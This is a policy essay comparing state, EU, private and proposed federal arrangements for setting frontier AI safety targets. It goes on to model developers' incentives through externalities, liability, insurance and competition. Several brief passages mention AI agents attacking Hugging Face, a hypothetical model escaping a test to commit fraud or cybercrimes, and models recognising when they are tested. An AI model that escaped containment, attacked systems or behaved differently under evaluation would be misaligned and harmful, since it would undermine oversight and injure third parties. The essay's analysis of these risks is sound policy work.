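The state laws passed so far fall between the two positions. They put most duties on the largest companies, which spares small developers. They require a safety framework but let the developer decide how demanding it is and choose most of its own targets. Other laws and proposals add outside auditors or have a private body write the standards. None of these laws or proposals uses a five-level maturity scale. The nearest equivalents are the topics a framework must cover and the thresholds at which a developer promises to act.

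### Laws that require a safety framework

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, lists ten topics the framework must address, including cybersecurity, incident response and the company's own use of its models.

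The second topic leaves the definition of acceptable risk to the company. The company has to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The act specifies how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but it covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of one without giving a probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Two companies could both comply even if one held back any model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year and the other set its limit at one in fifty.

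The list also includes national and international standards, but a company only has to describe how it approaches incorporating them. It could probably comply by explaining that it reads each new standard and adopts the parts it finds useful, so this requirement may not hold companies to a common level.

SB 53 does set a low minimum standard. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a company can't rely on whichever engineer is available. The company must also follow its protocols and review them at least once a year. For incident response, these requirements amount to roughly level 2 on the scale described earlier. They guarantee that a process exists, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable.

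The act also makes it harder to abandon a target quietly. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The developer may rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders can then see that the developer has lowered a target, although they can't prevent it.

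Penalising companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company whose framework commits it to 30 days of testing breaks the law if it stops after 20, while a rival that promised "appropriate testing" probably doesn't if it stops after five. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company in this group, so companies may worry more about embarrassment than the fine.

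Someone also has to notice the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is slightly harsh, because large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about complying with their frameworks, and the act protects safety staff who report violations. But companies write the summaries themselves, and the act doesn't require an independent check of them.

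When SB 53 became law, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced that California's Department of Technology would recommend updates to the law every year. The act itself limits this task to three definitions, which determine which models and companies the law covers. The department doesn't have to consider whether the companies' thresholds are strict enough.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets developers set their own thresholds. The amended text repeatedly refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" (New York State Senate, 2026). A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording may make frameworks more informative without making any threshold stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with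 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation.

New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. Large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The items that the act lists for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts, none of which concern safety. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. It could use these powers to make frameworks easier to compare, but the act gives it no explicit power to set a minimum level of safety.

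The European Union also starts with the developer's own judgement, but it gives a public authority more power to disagree. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, define their own tiers of risk, and explain how they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the result. The Commission can demand better safeguards against a serious systemic risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its provider. It can therefore object that a company did too little even if the company kept its promises, which California's Attorney General can't do under SB 53. Unlike with a published minimum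 standard, though, a company can't know in advance exactly where the Commission would object.

### What auditors compare a developer with

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act also sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, according to a law firm's briefing (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

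An audit holds companies to a minimum standard only if the auditor tests all of them against the same one. In Illinois, the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), which closely follow the laws in California and New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor can therefore establish that a framework covers the required topics and that the company follows it, but the company still picks the thresholds.

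One developer might add safeguards when a model doubles a novice's chance of making a known pathogen, while another might wait until the model multiplies that chance by ten. Both can pass an audit if they follow their own frameworks, because the audit assesses what Homewood and colleagues call compliance rather than adequacy.

Illinois's audits still improve on self-attestation. An auditor with access to the records may discover that a company skipped a test it had promised, whereas in California it might take a whistleblower to reveal this. The auditor might also report that a commitment is too vague to check, which would put some pressure on a company that had promised only "appropriate testing". The benefit depends largely on how thorough the audit is, since an auditor can do anything from reading policies to repeating the company's tests.

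The framework and audit duties both begin in 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. By then, the large developers will have had frameworks under California's law for two years, so the first auditors should have material to examine.

California took a different route in September 2026, with two laws about auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate organisations with proven expertise as independent verification organisations, and it has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which gives the bill's text and earlier versions, shows that each applicant proposes the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it will use. In principle, a verifier can therefore test a model against a more demanding standard than the company's own target. But verifiers may use different standards, so two of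 them could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The agency could reduce this problem by designating only verifiers whose methods are demanding enough. It must consider existing standards when it writes the criteria, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Even a strict common standard would not set a minimum for all developers, however, because SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls his bill a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

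Earlier versions of the law gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. In the first, certification would have been a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. A later version only created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This protects victims better but leaves developers with less to gain from hiring a verifier.

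The legislature also changed what an ordinary AI audit means. In an earlier draft, auditors would have assessed whether a model met the "minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" of state law. Under the final wording, they assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California sets few minimum safety requirements for AI models, so the earlier wording might have changed little at first. It would have been more useful once the state adopted more of them, because auditors would already have been responsible for checking models against them.

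The second law, AB 1405, deals with who may do such audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register that the state must set up by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors can do the audits the law covers. They must turn down work if a financial or personal interest would compromise their independence, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor might start discussing a job with the company within days of finishing the audit.

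These are sensible protections, but even an honest auditor needs a standard to judge the company against. The state would write that standard under the recommendations Newsom received in November.

### Private bodies that developers may choose

SB 813 grew out of a proposal to let private bodies set the standards. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, lists the organisation Fathom as its source. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of its model could not sue the developer under tort law, which lets people claim damages for injury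 or loss.

The protection might be very valuable, because without it a developer could face lawsuits over crimes committed by any of millions of users, with outcomes that are hard to predict. Ball worries that judges and juries with no particular expertise would end up writing the first real safety standards, through whichever cases reached them. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under an American scheme for compensating people injured by vaccines.

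Ball also compares AI with other technologies that the rest of the economy depends on. If someone uses a telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the telephone company. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone company doesn't listen to its customers' calls, while an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can often detect a dangerous request and refuse it. Ball can reply that a certified developer might have to do this, since he includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that governance should encourage.

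Ball thinks that even with this protection, a developer should probably be liable if its own model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. On that reasoning, his plan wouldn't have protected OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, because no customer was misusing the agents.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, partly on cost and technical standards, because nobody yet knows which approach works best. This gives developers a good deal of influence over their target, since they can choose between bodies or join none. Suppose the legal protection is worth $40 million a year to a developer, and meeting one body's standard would cost it $30 million a year, while meeting a more lenient body's would cost $5 million. The developer gains $10 million from joining the first and $35 million from the second, so it has a strong reason to pick the lenient one. If meeting the only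 available standard cost $50 million, the developer would do better to stay out.

The value of the protection limits how demanding a voluntary standard can be, unless developers have some other reason to join. The government can keep private bodies from competing to be the most lenient, at least in the worst cases, by refusing to authorise weak ones, and Ball's plan includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". But the government would then have to judge how strict a private standard should be, which is part of the work the plan was meant to spare it.

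Another safeguard is to punish a private body's members together. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes a version of private governance in which every member could lose its legal protection if one member had a safety failure, so companies would want to join a body with careful members and strict enforcement. Thomas objects that the plan also allows specialised bodies with only a few members, where this pressure would be weak, and prefers one body that every large developer must join.

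### A single body that developers must join

Thomas borrows his model from American finance, where an industry body called a self-regulatory organisation can write and enforce binding rules under government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Stock exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations, but companies that list their shares have more freedom than broker-dealers do.

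A company can choose between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, for example, and so between two sets of listing rules. But a broker-dealer has to join a self-regulatory organisation to trade, and Thomas notes that FINRA is its only option.

The difference has a good practical reason. An investor can see where a company lists its shares and refuse to buy them if the exchange's rules look weak. But a broker-dealer also trades with other firms and their customers, who didn't choose it. If broker-dealers could choose their rule-setter, one that picked the most lenient rule-setter could pass some of the risk on to people who had picked more carefully.

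Ball's plan treats AI developers like listed companies, while Thomas would treat them like broker-dealers. The broker-dealer comparison seems to fit catastrophic risks better, because a bank that suffers an AI-assisted attack has no say in which private body certified the model.

Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join the self-regulatory organisation. The agency would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose reports on thresholds and safeguards were mentioned earlier. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Members' fees would pay staff market wages.

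If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before release. If those results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the developer.

The organisation could also change its rules faster than a legislature can. In finance, minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need approval and public comment first, which often takes a few months. Thomas would use similar procedures for AI, so the organisation could replace an outdated test quickly while the agency kept the final say.

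A single developer couldn't lower this target alone, so for that developer it would be externally set. The industry would still partly choose its own target, since perhaps a dozen companies would belong and they might all prefer a standard that costs little to meet. Thomas accepts that companies could gain too much control, and relies on independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene to guard against this. He adds that technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying the public can't see, and that a dozen members are easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000 or more.

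But his own argument suggests that the agency's job would be difficult. He favours putting the industry in charge partly because governments struggle to attract and keep experts, and the agency would need some of the same experts to notice that a proposed level was too low. This doesn't rule out the arrangement, because criticising a written proposal is easier than producing one, especially when outsiders can comment too. But an agency with only a few generalists would probably approve most of what the companies sent it.

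Thomas points out that the EU's AI Act, as in finance, delegates technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. Engineers may well be the right people to agree on how to measure a risk, but how much of it the public should bear is a different kind of decision.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill covering itself and its competitors with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from 5 November. The bill builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework is meant only for companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

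These developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. These duties look much like a national version of the state laws, with compulsory outside review as in Illinois. None of them sets a common level of acceptable risk for everyday decisions, so developers would apparently keep choosing their own in their safety plans.

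The bill does set one limit that developers couldn't change. The government could block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. This power would apply only to risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

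Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading developers has caused damage or deaths on that scale. The power could still be useful, because it depends on future risk rather than past harm. But the government would have to persuade a judge before the model stopped, whereas the California panel would let officials halt a model first and defend the order in court afterwards. California's procedure would be safer if a model were already spreading or attacking and a delay of hours mattered. Anthropic's better protects companies against a mistaken or political order, a problem Anthropic has some experience of, since the Trump administration withdrew public access to its Fable model earlier in the year.

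The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, although the effect would depend on the bill's final wording. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Companies would benefit from one set of rules, but a state that found the federal rules too weak might no longer be able to add its own on those subjects. The September letter to the Senate opposed this kind of law.

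The early draft, like the competing proposals in Congress, has not become law. At the state level, Tam also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### Who does each job

The table gives each arrangement's position in December 2026. Here, "scale" means whatever a company's practices or models have to meet, even if it has no numbered levels.

| Arrangement and status | Who writes the scale | Who picks the level | Who checks | Who enforces |
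|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; in force | Legislature lists the topics; developer defines the thresholds | Developer | Developer, with reports to the state | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | Developer | Developer, with reports to a state office | Mainly the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; Act in force, Code voluntary | Act and Code set the duties; developer defines its risk tiers | Developer at first; Commission can demand more | EU AI Office | European Commission |
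| Illinois SB 315; signed, audits from 2028 | Much as in California | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer | State, through civil penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; signed, criteria due by 2028 and register by 2029 | Each verifier proposes its own methods | Verifier, if the developer hires one | Verifier or registered auditor | State can remove auditors, but can't make developers use a verifier |
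| Ball's private governance; proposal | Competing private bodies | Private body that the developer chooses | Private body | Private body and government, by withdrawing legal protection |
| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation; proposal | Industry body, with government approval | Industry body, with government approval | Industry body or outside auditors | Industry body and supervising agency |
| Anthropic's federal bill; private draft | Bill sets the duties; developer writes its safety plan | Developer, except for extreme near-term risks | Registered outside evaluators | Department of Commerce, through a federal judge when halting a model |

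The three American laws that require a framework let the developer choose its own safety level. This is true even in Illinois, which will require outside audits but has no common level for auditors to apply. California is building a process that could identify common standards, but developers would not have to follow them. A state could combine the two approaches by requiring auditors to test every large developer against the same published minimum. That would nearly establish a safety floor, but the state would still have to decide how high to set it.

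## Does a developer bear the cost of its own failures?

How high a minimum safety target needs to be depends partly on how much safety developers would choose without one. Economists usually start with who bears the losses when something goes wrong. For example, a factory that dumps its waste in a river saves the price of a treatment plant, while the fishermen downstream lose their catch. The lost catch is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. If the factory's owners count only their own costs, they will buy too little treatment, even if they have no ill intent and calculate correctly.

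An AI developer choosing a maturity level can make the same omission, and a short calculation shows how far short it would stop.

### The gap between private and social targets

Suppose that each maturity level costs a developer c dollars a year, so that level n costs c·n. With no safeguards at all (level 0), the yearly chance of a disaster is p₀, and each level halves it. The disaster would do H dollars' worth of harm, and the developer itself would pay for a share of that harm, λ, which lies between 0 and 1. A developer that cares only about its own costs picks the level that minimises

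c·n + λ·p₀·H/2ⁿ

The first term is the cost of safeguards. The second is the developer's share of the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability). Society bears all the harm, so the best level of safeguards for society minimises the same sum with λ = 1.

If levels didn't have to be whole numbers, the developer's best level would be log₂(λ·p₀·H·ln 2/c). Society's best level is the same expression without the λ, so it is higher by log₂(1/λ). A developer that pays for half the harm (λ = 1/2) stops one level short of society's best level, one that pays for a quarter stops two short, and one that pays for an eighth stops three short.

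The size of the disaster, H, doesn't change how far the developer's preferred maturity level falls below society's, because doubling H raises both by one level.

These figures are invented for illustration. Each level costs $50 million a year. The chance of disaster starts at 2% a year, and a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay for an eighth. The last two columns show the cost of safeguards plus the expected harm, counting an eighth of the harm for the developer and all of it for society.

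| Level | Yearly chance of disaster | Safeguards | Developer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $0 | $250 million | $2,000 million |
| 1 | 1% | $50 million | $175 million | $1,050 million |
| 2 | 0.5% | $100 million | $162.5 million | $600 million |
| 3 | 0.25% | $150 million | $181.3 million | $400 million |
| 4 | 0.125% | $200 million | $215.6 million | $325 million |
| 5 | 0.0625% | $250 million | $257.8 million | $312.5 million |

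The developer stops at level 2 because going to level 3 would cost it another $50 million a year and save it only about $31 million, although society as a whole would save $250 million. The best level for society is 5; a hypothetical sixth level would cost more than it saved. Compared with level 5, stopping at level 2 saves the developer $150 million a year on safeguards but leaves it and other people with an extra $437.5 million of expected harm.

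The loss depends heavily on how small the developer's share is. The next table keeps the other figures and changes only λ.

| Share of harm the developer pays for | Level it picks | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 5 | $312.5 million |
| 40% to 80% | 4 | $325 million |
| 20% to 40% | 3 | $400 million |
| 10% to 20% | 2 | $600 million |
| 5% to 10% | 1 | $1,050 million |
| Under 5% | 0 | $2,000 million |

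A developer that paid for half the harm would cost society only $12.5 million a year more than a perfect one, but a developer that paid for less than 5% would buy no safeguards.

### Harm that comes back to the developer

Lawsuits are only one way a failure costs a developer money. Suppose the disaster above costs the developer $12.5 billion in damages and also sends $30 billion worth of its business to rivals. The lost business deters the developer even though it isn't an extra loss to society, since the rivals gain it. The developer now stands to lose $42.5 billion, so it picks level 4 instead of level 2.

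In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews the economic research and finds that market pressure partly replaces liability for accidents that hurt a developer's customers, but does much less about accidents that hurt other people. Customers mostly notice failures that affect them, and they can't punish a developer for failures they don't notice. Chatbots that invent answers annoy paying customers, so developers have worked hard on the problem without being legally required to. But if a model copied itself out of a test and committed a string of cybercrimes, most of the victims would not be customers and couldn't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

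Customers who care about strangers would still struggle to compare developers' precautions against rare disasters, because even a careless developer will usually have had none. Trout offers a survey of machine learning experts as evidence that developers neglect such disasters. About 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the question also gave examples of everyday problems such as biased decisions, that share stayed the same, but fewer people answered "much more". The difference is suggestive at best, since respondents may have thought bias mattered less.

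A disaster could also damage every developer's reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had run their plants well. If an AI disaster caused a similar backlash, the developer responsible would suffer only part of the commercial damage, and its competitors would suffer the rest.

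Fear of bankruptcy can make a company more careful or less careful. A bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its present assets, so a profitable company may take more care than its present assets alone would give it reason to. Trout draws on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who show that the effect reverses when a company is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident, because spending on safeguards then increases the more likely risk. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position because they lose money quickly and need to keep their investors, and that pressure from rivals makes the problem worse.

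Government help may further reduce the share of the costs that a developer bears. If an AI company became so important to the economy that the government would rescue it after a disaster, or if taxpayers would pay for the clean-up, the company could ignore those costs. Trout adds that anyone who expects a harsh regulatory backlash should expect less of this help, since the government is unlikely to both punish and rescue the industry.

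An executive who expected enormous wealth or fame from success might accept a risk that the rest of the world would refuse, even if failure would kill everyone. People sometimes argue that developers need no extra incentive to prevent such an outcome because they would die too. Executives would certainly want to avoid that, but their own deaths, or even the deaths of everyone at their company, would be a tiny fraction of the harm.

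### Mistakes about the size of the risk

The illustration so far assumes that the developer knows the exact odds of a disaster. If it instead believes a disaster is a quarter as likely as it really is, the gap grows by two more levels, and the developer drops from level 2 to level 0. A developer that would pay for all the harm but thought a disaster was an eighth as likely as it really is would also stop at level 2, and making it pay more could not fix that.

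There are good reasons to expect such mistakes. People often treat very small probabilities as zero, and Trout cites research finding that managers do too. Managers also tend to stay in a post for only a few years, so most will have left before a one-in-200-year disaster happens. Trout adds that young companies with confident founders are especially prone to optimism.

Even an honest, careful developer might underestimate the risk. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, AI systems are improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The report adds that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes the risks even harder to assess. A developer could also overestimate the risk and spend too much on safeguards. But it has more reason to notice that mistake, because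 it loses its own money, while much of the harm from underestimating the risk falls on others.

The calculation also assumes that every level halves the risk for the same price, but upper levels may well be more expensive. Suppose the first level costs $50 million a year and each later level costs twice as much as the one before. Society's best level then falls to 3 and the developer's to 1. The gap narrows from three levels to two, but it costs society $450 million a year instead of $287.5 million. If instead every level had the same price but those above 2 did not reduce the risk, the gap would vanish, because nobody should pay for them.

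### When a developer's own choice is good enough

Letting a developer set its own safety maturity target works well enough when the developer would pay for most of the harm from an accident and has a fair idea of how likely that harm is. It would pay for most of it if the accident mainly hurt the company itself, or customers who could see what happened and leave. It would also pay if the accident hurt other people who could find out who was responsible, win in court and collect damages.

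Many ordinary AI failures meet these conditions. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer knows which product did it, can seek compensation under its contract and can warn other buyers. Such failures are frequent, so the developer quickly learns how often they happen. A minimum standard set by an outside body for this kind of reliability would add little except paperwork.

July's attack on Hugging Face is a less obvious case. It looks like a classic externality because the harm fell on another company. But investigators traced the attack to OpenAI within days, and Hugging Face can hire lawyers. OpenAI could bear a large share of the harm from an attack like this if the courts make it pay for the damage.

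If a terrorist used advice from several AI models to make a pathogen that killed people in thirty countries, investigators might never recover the conversations or establish which model enabled the attack. The victims would have to sue in a foreign court, and no company could pay them all. A developer might well bear less than 5% of the cost, and at that share the developer in the example buys no safeguards.

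The case for a floor therefore varies across a single developer's work. It is strongest for precautions against rare, very large harms to strangers, such as containing models during tests and preventing them from helping with biological weapons. A legislature could set a floor for these precautions and leave customer-facing reliability to the company without inconsistency.

### Making developers pay through the courts

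If developers pay for too little of the harm, one remedy is a law that makes it easier for victims to sue. Such a law would raise λ, and no official would have to pick a level. In the illustration, a developer that expected to pay for 80% of the harm would choose level 5 on its own.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when this beats a safety rule. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company's share of the harm depends on its chance of being sued and on its assets. If q is the chance of a lawsuit, y is the company's assets and h is the harm, then

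λ = q × (the smaller of h and y) / h

A developer with $25 billion and a 50% chance of being sued over a $100 billion disaster would expect to pay $12.5 billion, or one-eighth of the damage, which is the fraction used above.

Safety rules have a different weakness in Shavell's analysis. The regulator knows how dangerous companies are on average but can't tell them apart, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. A company that fears lawsuits, by contrast, adjusts its precautions to the danger it knows it poses.

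Three imaginary developers have the same costs and starting probability as before, but their disasters would do $6.25 billion, $25 billion and $100 billion of harm, so their best levels are 1, 3 and 5. The table shows the total yearly cost to society of all three under each remedy, using the best single floor in each case.

| Remedy | Developers pay for half the harm | Developers pay for an eighth |
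|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $675 million | $1,225 million |
| Floor alone | $764 million, with the floor at level 4 | $764 million, with the floor at level 4 |
| Both | $662.5 million, with the floor at level 1 | $764 million, with the floor at level 4 |

When developers pay for half the harm they cause, liability works better than a floor (a required minimum maturity level). The most dangerous developer goes to level 4 without being told to, and the middle one goes to level 2. Adding a floor still helps a little because the safest developer would otherwise do nothing, but the floor can be very low. When developers pay for only an eighth of the harm, liability works much worse than a floor, and adding it to a floor changes nothing because no developer goes above level 4.

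Shavell proves the general version of these results. If companies are certain to be sued and can always pay, liability alone is best. If their incentives are somewhat weaker, a combination of liability and regulation is best, with a lower regulatory standard than would be needed without liability. If their incentives are very weak, safety depends entirely on regulation.

A real regulator might know more than Shavell's does. If testing a model's capabilities let officials tell the three developers apart, they could set floors at levels 1, 3 and 5 and reduce the total to $637.5 million, lower than any total in the table. Officials could also set the wrong levels, which would cost money.

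*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm they cause, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these factors don't all favour the same system. Developers know most about their own systems, which favours liability. The largest can pay for all but the worst disasters. But lawsuits are unlikely when harm is hard to trace or spread over many people, which favours regulation. Liability is normally cheaper to run, because courts only get involved after an accident while inspectors have to visit every company, but there are so few leading AI developers that inspecting them all would be fairly cheap.

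Shavell concludes that liability is suited to typical accidents, but that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints. On that view, liability is enough to deal with a chatbot's bad advice, but the risk of a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen also requires a safety rule.

Raising λ to 1 could also go too far. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that courts and regulators both misjudge which precautions are worthwhile, and that a company may keep only part of the benefit it creates. If an AI model helps to cure a disease, patients gain far more than the developer earns. A developer that might have to pay for all the harm, and might sometimes be held liable by mistake, could abandon a model that was good for society overall. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that protecting companies that follow the rules from lawsuits can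 be better in such cases. This gives some support to Ball's plan to protect certified developers, provided the certification standard is sensible.

### Making developers buy insurance

A company that can't pay damages, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has little reason to fear a lawsuit. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. The company pays for possible disasters in advance through its premiums, which are lower if it takes more care. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, cites studies of environmental accidents which found that firms with few assets took less care and that compulsory insurance helped.

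He expected to find the same problem among AI developers but largely didn't. He tested whether each company could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, which he considers roughly the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and OpenAI's position was unclear because it depended on whether investors would support it. These figures date from mid-2025, and OpenAI especially has grown a lot since.

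Trout's result is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, but a company that can pay for that may be unable to pay for a $500 billion one. Ability to pay is also only half of Shavell's formula. Alphabet is wealthy, but it wouldn't have to pay for a disaster that nobody could trace to its models.

Trout thinks that other problems matter more than developers' lack of money, including overconfidence, the industry's shared reputation, the pressure of competition and too little safety research. Companies underinvest in this research because it costs a lot at the start and much of the benefit goes to competitors who read the results. He argues that insurers could help with several of these problems. They can fund research, as American car insurers have done by paying for a joint institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they can inspect customers and refuse to cover careless ones. Their own regulators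 also force them to take rare events seriously. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to be 99.5% confident of surviving a year's foreseeable losses.

The effect of insurance depends on what the insurer can observe about the developer's safeguards. Suppose the developer in the first illustration, which would pay $12.5 billion after a disaster, had to buy another $20 billion of cover. If the premium fell whenever the developer improved its safeguards, the developer would move from level 2 to level 3, which would help but still leave it two levels short. If instead the policy covered the first $20 billion of damages and the premium were the same at every level, the developer would lose nothing in a disaster, so it would gain nothing from safeguards and would drop to level 0. This problem, which economists call moral hazard, can make badly designed insurance worse than none.

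Insurers have a mixed record. Trout cites critics who found insurers undercharging to win customers and encouraging companies to tick boxes or hide information. The operators of Three Mile Island had liability insurance when the accident happened. Trout replies that the insurer made real efforts to monitor its customers and that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without it, but he accepts that the sceptics have a point.

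Insurers already cover some small AI failures. Brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the problems seen so far, such as invented answers and copyright claims, although more insurers are starting to exclude AI. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurance therefore leaves out much of the harm that developers have the least incentive to prevent.

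Trout doesn't expect the market to fill this gap on its own. He wants the government to require a few leading developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from one specialised insurer that they own together. That insurer would inspect its members, set conditions and refuse to cover any developer that didn't meet them. Because the developers would legally need the cover, the insurer's conditions would become a minimum safety standard. Trout would also stop developers from using insurers that they own individually, since a developer insured by its own subsidiary would again be choosing its own target.

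## Does a self-chosen target survive competition?

A developer that sets its own target has to consider its rivals as well as its share of the harm. It might think six more weeks of testing worthwhile, but it could lose customers if a competitor releases a similar model in the fifth week. Whether a high target survives depends largely on how much a developer could gain by dropping it while its rivals keep theirs.

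### Two games

Suppose developers A and B each choose a high or low level of safety. The figures measure only what each outcome is worth to the developers, not the harm to everyone else.

| | B chooses high | B chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses high** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **A chooses low** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B goes high, A gets 10 by going low and 8 by going high. If B goes low, A gets 5 by going low and 2 by going high. So A goes low whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 5 each, although both would have preferred 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to go high doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking the promise. Being able to see each other's level doesn't help either in a single round.

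Repetition can help keep targets high. Suppose each developer sets a high target until the other sets a low one, and then sets a low target in every later round. Cheating gains 2 now and loses 3 in each later round, so it brings no net gain on average if the chance of another round is always at least 40%. This only works if each developer quickly finds out what the other did and one round of cheating isn't enough to win the whole market.

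The next case differs in one number. A developer that sets a low target while its rival is careful gets 7 instead of 10, perhaps because some customers leave or a court awards damages.

| | B chooses high | B chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses high** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 7 |
| **A chooses low** | A gets 7, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Each developer now does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game. Both choosing a high level is stable if each can see the other's level, since neither gains by dropping. Both choosing a low level is also stable, because a developer that moves to a high level alone lowers its payoff from 5 to 2.

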